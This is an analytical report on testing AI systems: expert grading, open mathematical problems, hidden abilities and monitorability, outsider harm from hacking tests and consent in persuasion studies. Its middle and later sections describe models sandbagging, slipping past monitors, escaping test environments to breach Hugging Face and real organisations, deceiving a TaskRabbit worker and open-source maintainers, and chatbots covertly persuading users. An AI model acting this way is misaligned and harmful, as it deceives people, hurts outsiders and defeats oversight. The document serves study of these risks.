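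Formal proof is especially useful when the experts are wrong, because testers who rely on expert opinion would mark a correct answer wrong. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the usual school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026).

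Outside computer-checked mathematics, a scoring program may accept work that doesn't do the job. For example, code can pass every automatic test and still be useless to the person who asked for it. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for "reward hacks", in which a system gets a high score in an unintended way. It then corrects the scores. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

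Testers can also check whether a system's answers agree with each other. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that an event will happen by 2030 and a 20% chance that it will happen by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. At least one of them must be off by five percentage points or more, and a tester can work this out without knowing anything about the event. But consistent answers may all be wrong. A system that gave 30% for both dates would pass this check whatever the true chances were.

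Testers can score predictions by waiting for the outcomes and counting how often the forecaster was right, even if it knows far more than they do. This takes time and a lot of questions. Telling a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes roughly 600 questions for each. Waiting doesn't work well for advice. If a government follows a system's economic plan and avoids a recession, nobody learns whether a recession would have happened without the plan.

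That leaves questions of judgement, such as which research project to start or whether a philosophical argument is any good. METR's November update included some of these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

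These results are informative because the models were apparently still worse than the people grading them. Expert grading becomes misleading once a system is better than the experts. Suppose experts are right on 90% of a set of hard yes-or-no questions, and testers use the experts' answers as the key. A system that is always right would score 90%, while one that gives the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, would score 100%. The testers could ask the better system to explain each disagreement, and sometimes they would see that it was right. But they may be unable to follow the explanation, or may be persuaded by a bad one.

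### Unsolved problems as tests

Testing a system on an unsolved problem avoids some of these difficulties. Nobody can leak the answer, because nobody has it. If many experts have tried and failed, a system that succeeds has done something they couldn't. In mathematics, a computer can often check the proof.

AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. This ranking leaves less room for cherry-picking than a company's list of its own successes. djbinder also found little support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results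 and a quarter of people's over the past decade.

Even so, open problems are awkward to use as a measure of ability. Nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it. Experts have failed to solve some for generations, while others remain open mainly because few people have tried them. Once solved, a problem can't be used again as an open problem. A system that solves five of ten problems is also very different from one that solves five of a thousand, but the companies' announcements may look the same. Companies could fix this by naming the problems in advance and reporting failures, but the failures would still be hard to interpret, since a conjecture may be false or impossible to prove from the usual axioms.

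Demis Hassabis has proposed a test with a known answer. As The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to make a major discovery, but physicists could grade it easily. They could check, for example, whether its theory explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured but Newton's theory couldn't explain. They could also check whether it correctly predicts how much the Sun bends starlight, because Einstein's 1911 calculation gave only half the right amount.

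In practice, it is hard to keep later writing out of the training data. A modern editor's introduction to an old paper could give the answer away. The question could too, since asking the system for a new theory of gravity would direct it to the right problem. Surviving books and papers from before 1911 are also a small fraction of what developers use to train current models, so a failure might reflect a lack of material. A pass would be impressive, but it would mainly be evidence about the training method, because the system tested would not be the one that companies sell.

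### The mathematicians' objection

Using open problems as tests may also harm the field they come from. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

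1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is a means to it.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because it took new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them.
3. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.
4. So the companies can produce solutions much faster than anyone gains the understanding that used to come with them.
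5. Producing them at this pace could damage the slow, human process by which mathematicians train students and develop ideas.

A later case gives the third step some support. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit, something a proof checker can't detect.

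A correct proof is still good evidence that an AI system can prove hard theorems, whether or not anyone learns from it, so these steps don't show that open problems are a bad measure of AI. The medallists argue that this measurement benefits the companies but harms mathematicians.

*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example of what people learn from a problem they don't solve. Gowers, who also won the Fields Medal, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, and began by writing down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. Gowers noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and he found the topic much easier when it later came up in lessons.

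Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doesn't think the declaration's first step describes all mathematicians. Some want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and Gowers doesn't want to tell them their attitude is wrong. Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models and free use of others, but has never taken payment from the company.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen adds that if machines can solve the most celebrated problems, that is itself a discovery about how hard those problems were. In the same article, the mathematician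 M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

Although Doğan's reply shows that mathematicians share the blame, the harm could be just as real. Nguyen's example shows that mathematics can cope with a proof nobody fully understands, but not that it can cope with dozens of them in six months, since the classification took decades. The case against the benchmark therefore seems strongest on speed and credit. Companies could address both by holding back an announcement until they have written up the ideas and traced the earlier work. They would still learn what their system can do, but they would lose some publicity and perhaps the race to be first.

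### When a low score hides ability

A system may do worse on a test than it could, even when the tasks are hard enough and can be marked reliably. One cause is under-elicitation, in which testers don't do enough to bring out an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 before OpenAI changed two settings is a clear example. Another cause is deliberate underperformance, in which a system intentionally gives a worse answer than it could. Turing's machine, which makes arithmetic mistakes to pass for human, would be an example.

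A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Recognition alone need not lower a capability score, and the system might even try harder. It is a bigger problem in tests of what a system is inclined to do. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Anthropic models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in safety tests, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

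Testers can find under-elicitation by trying again with a better harness, more time or clearer instructions. Deliberate underperformance is harder to find, because a successful case looks like inability. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer has been one of the best sources of evidence. If a transcript shows a system trying several sensible approaches and getting stuck, it is more believable that a low score reflects inability.

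AISI studies how "monitorable" AI systems are, meaning how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, and that evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected. These findings don't show that models are hiding abilities in ordinary tests, but they do mean that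 testers would be less likely to notice if they were.

Developers rely on negative results to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

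METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses what the company reported about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

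The argument that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage no longer holds once models become capable enough to do so. It also depends on tests that show what a model can't do, and hidden abilities would undermine those results.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a failed test should reassure anyone. Suppose testers think before the test that there is a 30% chance that a system has some dangerous ability. Systems without the ability always fail, while systems with it fail a fraction f of the time, for any of the reasons above. After a failure, the chance that the system has the ability is

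0.3 × f ÷ (0.3 × f + 0.7).

| How often capable systems fail | Chance that a system that failed is capable |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 30% |

If a system has a 30% chance of being capable, and incapable systems always fail the test, what a failure shows depends on how often capable systems fail. If they fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the system is capable to about 15%. If they fail 90% of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 28%. The same result can therefore be fairly good evidence or almost none, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

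Repeating the test helps only if the system could fail for a different reason each time. With f at 40%, a second, independent failure would lower the chance that the system has the capability from 15% to about 6%. But if the testers used the same poor harness twice, or the system recognised both tests and held back, the chance would stay at 15%.

Testers can estimate f by trying the test on systems they already know to be capable, or by counting how often a system that failed at first did much better when other people worked with it later. Both methods work reasonably well for under-elicitation but are likely to underestimate deliberate underperformance, because a system that has never revealed an ability will not be among the known cases.

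How small f, the rate at which capable systems fail the test, has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the system is capable. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the system is capable is above 5%, so a failed test that leaves a 15% chance shouldn't change the decision. For a failure to justify skipping the precaution in this example, testers would have to show that f is below about 12%. Some companies use similar logic in their policies and treat a threshold as met when testers can't rule it out.

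## Harm to outsiders from capability tests

A failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make the system succeed. When the ability in question is hacking, trying hard can mean giving a system realistic targets, good tools and few restraints. Outsiders, meaning people and organisations that neither run the test nor take part in it, may then get hurt. The argument that such tests raise a special ethical problem runs as follows:

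1. To decide how to protect people from a system, decision-makers need an estimate of the most it could do.
2. They can get a good estimate only from realistic tests with some protections switched off.
3. A capable enough system can harm outsiders during such a test.
4. Those outsiders have not agreed to the risk.
5. Anyone who exposes people to serious harm without their agreement needs a stronger justification than that the work is useful.
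6. So these tests need a special justification.

Someone can accept all six steps and still run the tests. The first two are reasons for running them.

### Why testers switch off protections

A company deciding how strongly to guard a model has to know what a determined criminal could get out of it, and typical performance doesn't show that. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, however, that successes give testers only a lower bound on a system's ability. Pushing the system harder can raise that bound but can't establish an upper one. Taking more risks in testing therefore won't make a decision-maker certain that a model lacks some ability. If safeguards are easy to add, it may be better to assume that the model has the ability and skip the test.

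Beth Barnes, who led tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, describes the method behind the second step in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*. Testers watch how a model fails, consider whether it could succeed with slightly different tools, and then supply those tools. They also remove obstacles such as classifiers, the separate programs that companies usually release with models to block dangerous requests. A hacking test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers, and anyone who stole the model or got around them would have a more capable system than the test had shown. OpenAI (2026) ran its July tests without these classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability.

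This reasoning is a stronger argument for switching off classifiers than for connecting a model to the live internet. AISI allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Testers can often supply copies of the tools instead. Testers would then learn less about how well a model finds what it needs, but the model would have fewer ways to reach outsiders.

### The incidents of July 2026

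Three sets of tests that came to light in July and August 2026 show that the third step can happen in practice. In all three, the testers had switched off protections against misuse for hacking. The tests differed in how much internet access the testers meant to allow.

| Tester | Internet access | Main known consequences for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, except for installing software | Intruders in Hugging Face's systems reached internal data and credentials |
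| AISI | Deliberately allowed | Attempts to deceive and attack real people, without known lasting harm |
| Irregular, a contractor | Meant to be blocked, but open by mistake | Intrusions into a real website and several organisations' systems |

OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. While looking for answers, they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

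Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but staff had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the intrusion to law enforcement. When they asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the test that caused the intrusion.

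OpenAI also found that its models had got into four accounts on four other services. The models had also used a customer's application running on the cloud platform Modal, though Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform itself was not compromised.

None of this improved the models' test scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Testers learn little about the differences between models from tasks that no model can solve, and in this case such tasks seem to have caused much of the danger.

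AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. The most serious was an attempt to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, which a maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but this leaves out smaller harms, such as the time people spent dealing with the deception. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

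Irregular, which runs security tests for several AI companies, told models they had no internet access when they did. One OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of its fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reports no known impact beyond the site's own data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models in Irregular's tests had also entered the systems of three real organisations. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed, so a finding of no known harm depends partly on how thoroughly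 people have looked.

Testers can easily underestimate this kind of risk, because a rare accident becomes likely if they run enough tests. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one intrusion in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^n.

For 100 runs this is about 0.4%, but for 141,006 runs it is over 99%.

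AISI's rate was far higher. Nine of its 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had problems, or about one in five. The last of its ten problem runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI had opened the internet on purpose, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access might have been possible. AISI's runs also influenced each other, because some models reused accounts that earlier ones had left.

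A model may keep attacking even when it has evidence that its target is real. In July, Anthropic thought its models had mostly acted on the false belief that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally went on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Claude model stopped by itself during Irregular's tests, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

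*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI incident. In simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Simulations are imperfect evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, but these results suggest that clearer instructions would not be enough to protect outsiders. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

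### Risk without agreement

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the software maintainers in AISI's. An organisation doesn't agree to be attacked by connecting to the internet, even if it expects attacks, just as a shopkeeper who expects shoplifters hasn't given anyone permission to steal.

A better reply is that outsiders benefit from the tests and would agree to them if asked. Most people probably want somebody to find out whether a new model can break into hospitals before criminals get it. But the public and the developer share the benefits, while a few people bear the harm from an accident. Hugging Face's staff might reasonably support testing in general and still object to a test that puts their own systems at risk.

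The fifth step can't require everyone's consent, since that would rule out much of ordinary life. Airlines, for example, fly over people's houses without asking. People tolerate this partly because the risk is tiny and many of them fly too. It also helps that someone other than the airline sets the safety rules, and that the airline has to pay if a plane crashes into a house.

Capability tests compare badly with this. In July 2026, the testers had mostly decided what risk was acceptable, and the people at risk had no say. AISI has a stronger claim than a company to decide for the public, because it is part of the British government. Yet it acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

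New laws may not fill the gap either. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, citing the breach as an example. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers would therefore not have to report even a much more damaging accident in a test like OpenAI's. The bill was drafted before anyone had disclosed the breach, which may explain the omission.

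A capability test that could harm outsiders should have a justification beyond its usefulness. The testers should be able to show that the result matters, that they have no safer way to get it, and that they have made the remaining risk small. Someone independent should be able to stop the test, and the testers should compensate anyone they harm.

### The hired worker and the bomb

An earlier test involved an outsider on purpose. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called ARC tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself to other computers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI checked to see whether GPT-4 could take over the world* reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, had founded ARC two years earlier. In one exercise, GPT-4 sought help from a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.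 When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC misled a stranger, but the harm was small, and ARC kept much tighter control than the testers of 2026 did. A researcher copied GPT-4's messages into the chat by hand and could have taken over if a message seemed likely to upset the worker. For riskier exercises, such as emails designed to steal passwords, ARC used its own staff or people who had agreed to take part.

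This kind of supervision is hard to maintain for more capable systems. The runs in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, too much for a researcher to relay every action by hand. A supervisor can also stop only the messages they recognise as harmful. That was probably enough for GPT-4, but it would be less reliable for a model that is better at deception than the supervisor is at spotting it.

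Some people complained that letting a model try to take over the world to see whether it can is like pressing a bomb's button to see if it works. The journalist Kelsey Piper defended the tests in Vox. The comparison does seem unfair to ARC. OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 to the public, and some users would have tried the same things with nobody watching. ARC could also learn what it wanted to know without letting anything terrible happen. For example, if GPT-4 wrote a convincing email to steal a password, researchers could tell it that the email had worked and see what it did next.

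The comparison fits OpenAI's breach better. The only way pressing a bomb's button can show that the bomb works is by setting it off. Similarly, the clearest evidence that OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended company was that they had done it. OpenAI treated the breach as evidence that abilities seen in simulations carry over to real systems. That was worth learning, but the test was supposed to measure the models' abilities without attacking anyone.

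### Gain-of-function research and Christiano's reply

Christiano himself compared some of ARC's work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus or other organism new abilities. For example, they may make a virus spread more easily between mammals to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. Biologists and AI testers both create some of the danger they want to measure, and an accident in either field could harm people outside the laboratory.

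The analogy is closest when testers make a model more capable by giving it better tools or training it further. Christiano thought further training would call for more care.

The comparison with virus research is weaker when testers examine a model that a company is about to release. A biologist who modifies a virus may create something that would not otherwise exist, but GPT-4 already existed when ARC tested it, and people at OpenAI and some of its customers were already using it under less supervision.

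This defence is harder to apply to OpenAI's breach. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company can't justify the test by the danger of releasing it untested. OpenAI could still argue that it needed to know how securely to guard the model, or what to expect from later ones.

Unlike a virus, which can spread on its own, a model also needs a computer to run on. AISI shut down its tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the problem, which nobody could do with an escaped virus, but the activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI started its investigation on July 19, about a week after its models had entered Hugging Face's systems. A model would be much more like a virus if it could copy itself to computers outside the testers' control, which is one of the abilities ARC was looking for.

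Christiano's main reply to critics was that underestimating a model and "walking into danger" was, at that point, a much larger risk than causing an accident during a test, as long as the tests were managed carefully. He also thought that ARC's test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release of GPT-4 was.

The reply holds only if the result of the test can change a decision, and if the test risks less than going without it. A simple way to check is to compare

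D × L with A × H,

where D is the chance that the test leads to a better decision, L is the harm that this decision would prevent, A is the chance of an accident during the test, and H is the harm the accident would do.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having an ability that would cause $10 billion of damage after release. If the ability exists, a test would reveal it 60% of the time. The test also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $500 million, so its expected harm is $5 million.

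| What the company does if the test reveals the ability | D | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds the model back | 1.2% | $120 million |
| Holds it back one time in twenty | 0.06% | $6 million |
| Releases it anyway | 0 | $0 |

The test is clearly worth the risk in the first case and barely worth it in the second. In the third, outsiders bear a risk with no benefit. The same test can therefore be justified at one company and not at another, depending on what each would do with the result.

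AISI's July exercise is harder to justify. Its immediate purpose was to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Better networks improve later tests, which may inform important decisions, but this benefit is less direct than finding out whether a particular model is safe to release. It seems too weak a reason to give models open internet access with their protections switched off, especially since the comparison may not have required that access.

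Whether running a test is less risky than skipping it depends on what would happen without the test. ARC didn't control the release of GPT-4, so it could reasonably take the release for granted and ask whether testing first would make things better. OpenAI can't reason this way about its own models, because it decides whether to release them. If testing a model and releasing it untested would both be dangerous, the company can withhold it or release it only with the protections it would use for a highly dangerous model.

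Testing can even be the riskier choice by this standard. In the example above, there is a 0.8% chance (2% × 40%) that the model has the ability and the test misses it. If the company would have held the model back without a test, but releases it because the test found nothing, the expected damage is $80 million, on top of the $5 million from possible accidents. The company might still argue that the model's benefits are worth that, but this is a different defense of testing from Christiano's, which was about preventing harm.

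Christiano's judgement seems right for GPT-4, which was much less capable than the models of 2026 and which ARC supervised closely, but it may not hold for later models. Greater ability makes it more dangerous to underestimate a model, but also makes accidents during tests more likely and more damaging. Nobody has shown that the risk from underestimating a model always grows faster than the risk from testing it, so testers need to compare the two again for each new generation.

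### Systems too capable to test

Some people think no test of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could be safe enough. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes the underlying argument in the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argues that every safeguard has some chance of failing and that a superintelligent system would exploit any hole, however small, which could lead to a catastrophe for everyone. Hunt therefore considers imperfect safeguards unacceptable and wants a global pause in the development of the most advanced models. If the argument is right, it also applies to test environments.

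Hunt raised this with Jan Leike, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some safeguards are "good enough" and others aren't. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that safeguards can never be certain to work, but he thought efforts to make AI controllable might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

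Leike is right that a small chance of failure doesn't by itself rule something out, since every alternative has risks too. But testers have to know roughly how large the chance is, which is hardest to estimate when a system can find weaknesses they can't. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had described as "highly isolated". OpenAI had overestimated its defences even though the models weren't superintelligent.

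Hunt's argument is a stronger reason not to build a superintelligent system than not to test one. Once the system exists, refusing to test it doesn't make it safe, and using it untested would probably be worse than testing it. Testers could keep it shut down, but only if everyone with access agreed.

Much also depends on how quickly AI improves. Hunt expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to happen "essentially overnight", which would leave developers no time to test anything in between. If progress is more gradual, they can test each model before building a more capable one, and stop while they can still contain what they have. But they would have to stop without being sure that the next model would be too dangerous to test, and their competitors might not stop.

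## Consent and deception in tests on people and machines

Participants in a capability test have usually agreed to take part, but outsiders harmed by it have not. Participants' consent means little if they didn't understand what they were agreeing to, and some tests work only if participants lack that understanding. A similar problem arises for the system being tested, if it has interests that matter morally.

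### Consent, debriefing and review

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what will happen to them, what the risks are and that they can stop. If researchers have to mislead participants, an ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand, and the researchers normally explain the deception afterwards, which is called debriefing. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the study justifies it, no honest method would work, and the researchers don't expect to cause physical pain or severe distress.

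A very persuasive AI system weakens all of these safeguards. People can't easily judge the risk of talking to a system more persuasive than anyone they have met, and a participant whose mind has changed may see no reason to withdraw. In debriefing, researchers may have to reverse the effects of a system that is more persuasive than they are. Committees are also used to treating conversations about politics as harmless.

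### Persuasion experiments with consent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

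In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

The AI systems lost their advantage over the debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the systems normally win by making more factual claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

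All participants gave informed consent, and a committee at Oxford and a research board at AISI approved the work. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. The conversations look like persuasion by this standard, but people can't inspect a reason properly if they can't tell whether it is true.

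Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Debriefing can probably remove some effects sooner. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for debriefing because researchers can point to what was false. After a conversation about tax policy, nobody can tell a participant what they would have thought without it.

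In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. In simulated exchanges, the default model did not reveal its instructions when asked, so participants might not have found out by asking.

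After eight weeks, opinions had moved by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation, and their opinions moved by 0.49 points. One reason for the gap is that 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

When participants consented to the study, they knew they might encounter persuasive information, but they didn't know the topic or the method. Yale and Columbia ruled the study exempt from full ethics review. In the paper's ethics statement, the researchers describe what they told people beforehand but don't mention a debriefing.

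The small effect doesn't show that the exemption was right, because nobody knew the result when the universities decided. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the arguments. When only a third had done so after five weeks, they added features to the chatbot that encouraged people to talk about economics.

Their earlier pilot is a harder case. For about a week, some of its 4,423 participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The others used one instructed to give a balanced account. The researchers sensibly required the chatbot to drop the advocacy if someone seemed distressed. But the pilot shifted attitudes about five times as much as the main experiment did. About eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still slightly less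 likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A short debriefing could address this belief about a health risk.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI system, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person. Those who knew the truth argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and they changed their own minds more. Disclosure respects people's right to choose, but in these experiments it also made them easier to influence.

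### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without consent on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over roughly four months. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and a draft paper reported a success rate of up to 18% for the AI, compared with about 3% for people. The AI accounts received 137 deltas, or one for about 8% of their comments, so the draft's rates must have been calculated on some other basis.

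The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, in a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had used a separate model to guess users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, so that the AI could tailor its comments to them. The moderators also reported that the researchers had switched to these personalised arguments without first consulting the university's ethics commission.

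404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes the university's statement that its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

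| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Velez and colleagues | Zurich researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were in a study? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What did the researchers hide? | Whether the partner was a person or an AI | The instruction to argue against the user's view | The study, the AI and the false identities |
| Who reviewed it? | An Oxford committee and an AISI board approved it | Two universities ruled it exempt | A committee gave non-binding advice |

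The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Disclosure could indeed have made the study less realistic, since people who know they are in a study may be more guarded. Velez and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own experiment. The users had also asked for arguments against their views, and the researchers had checked each comment for harmful content.

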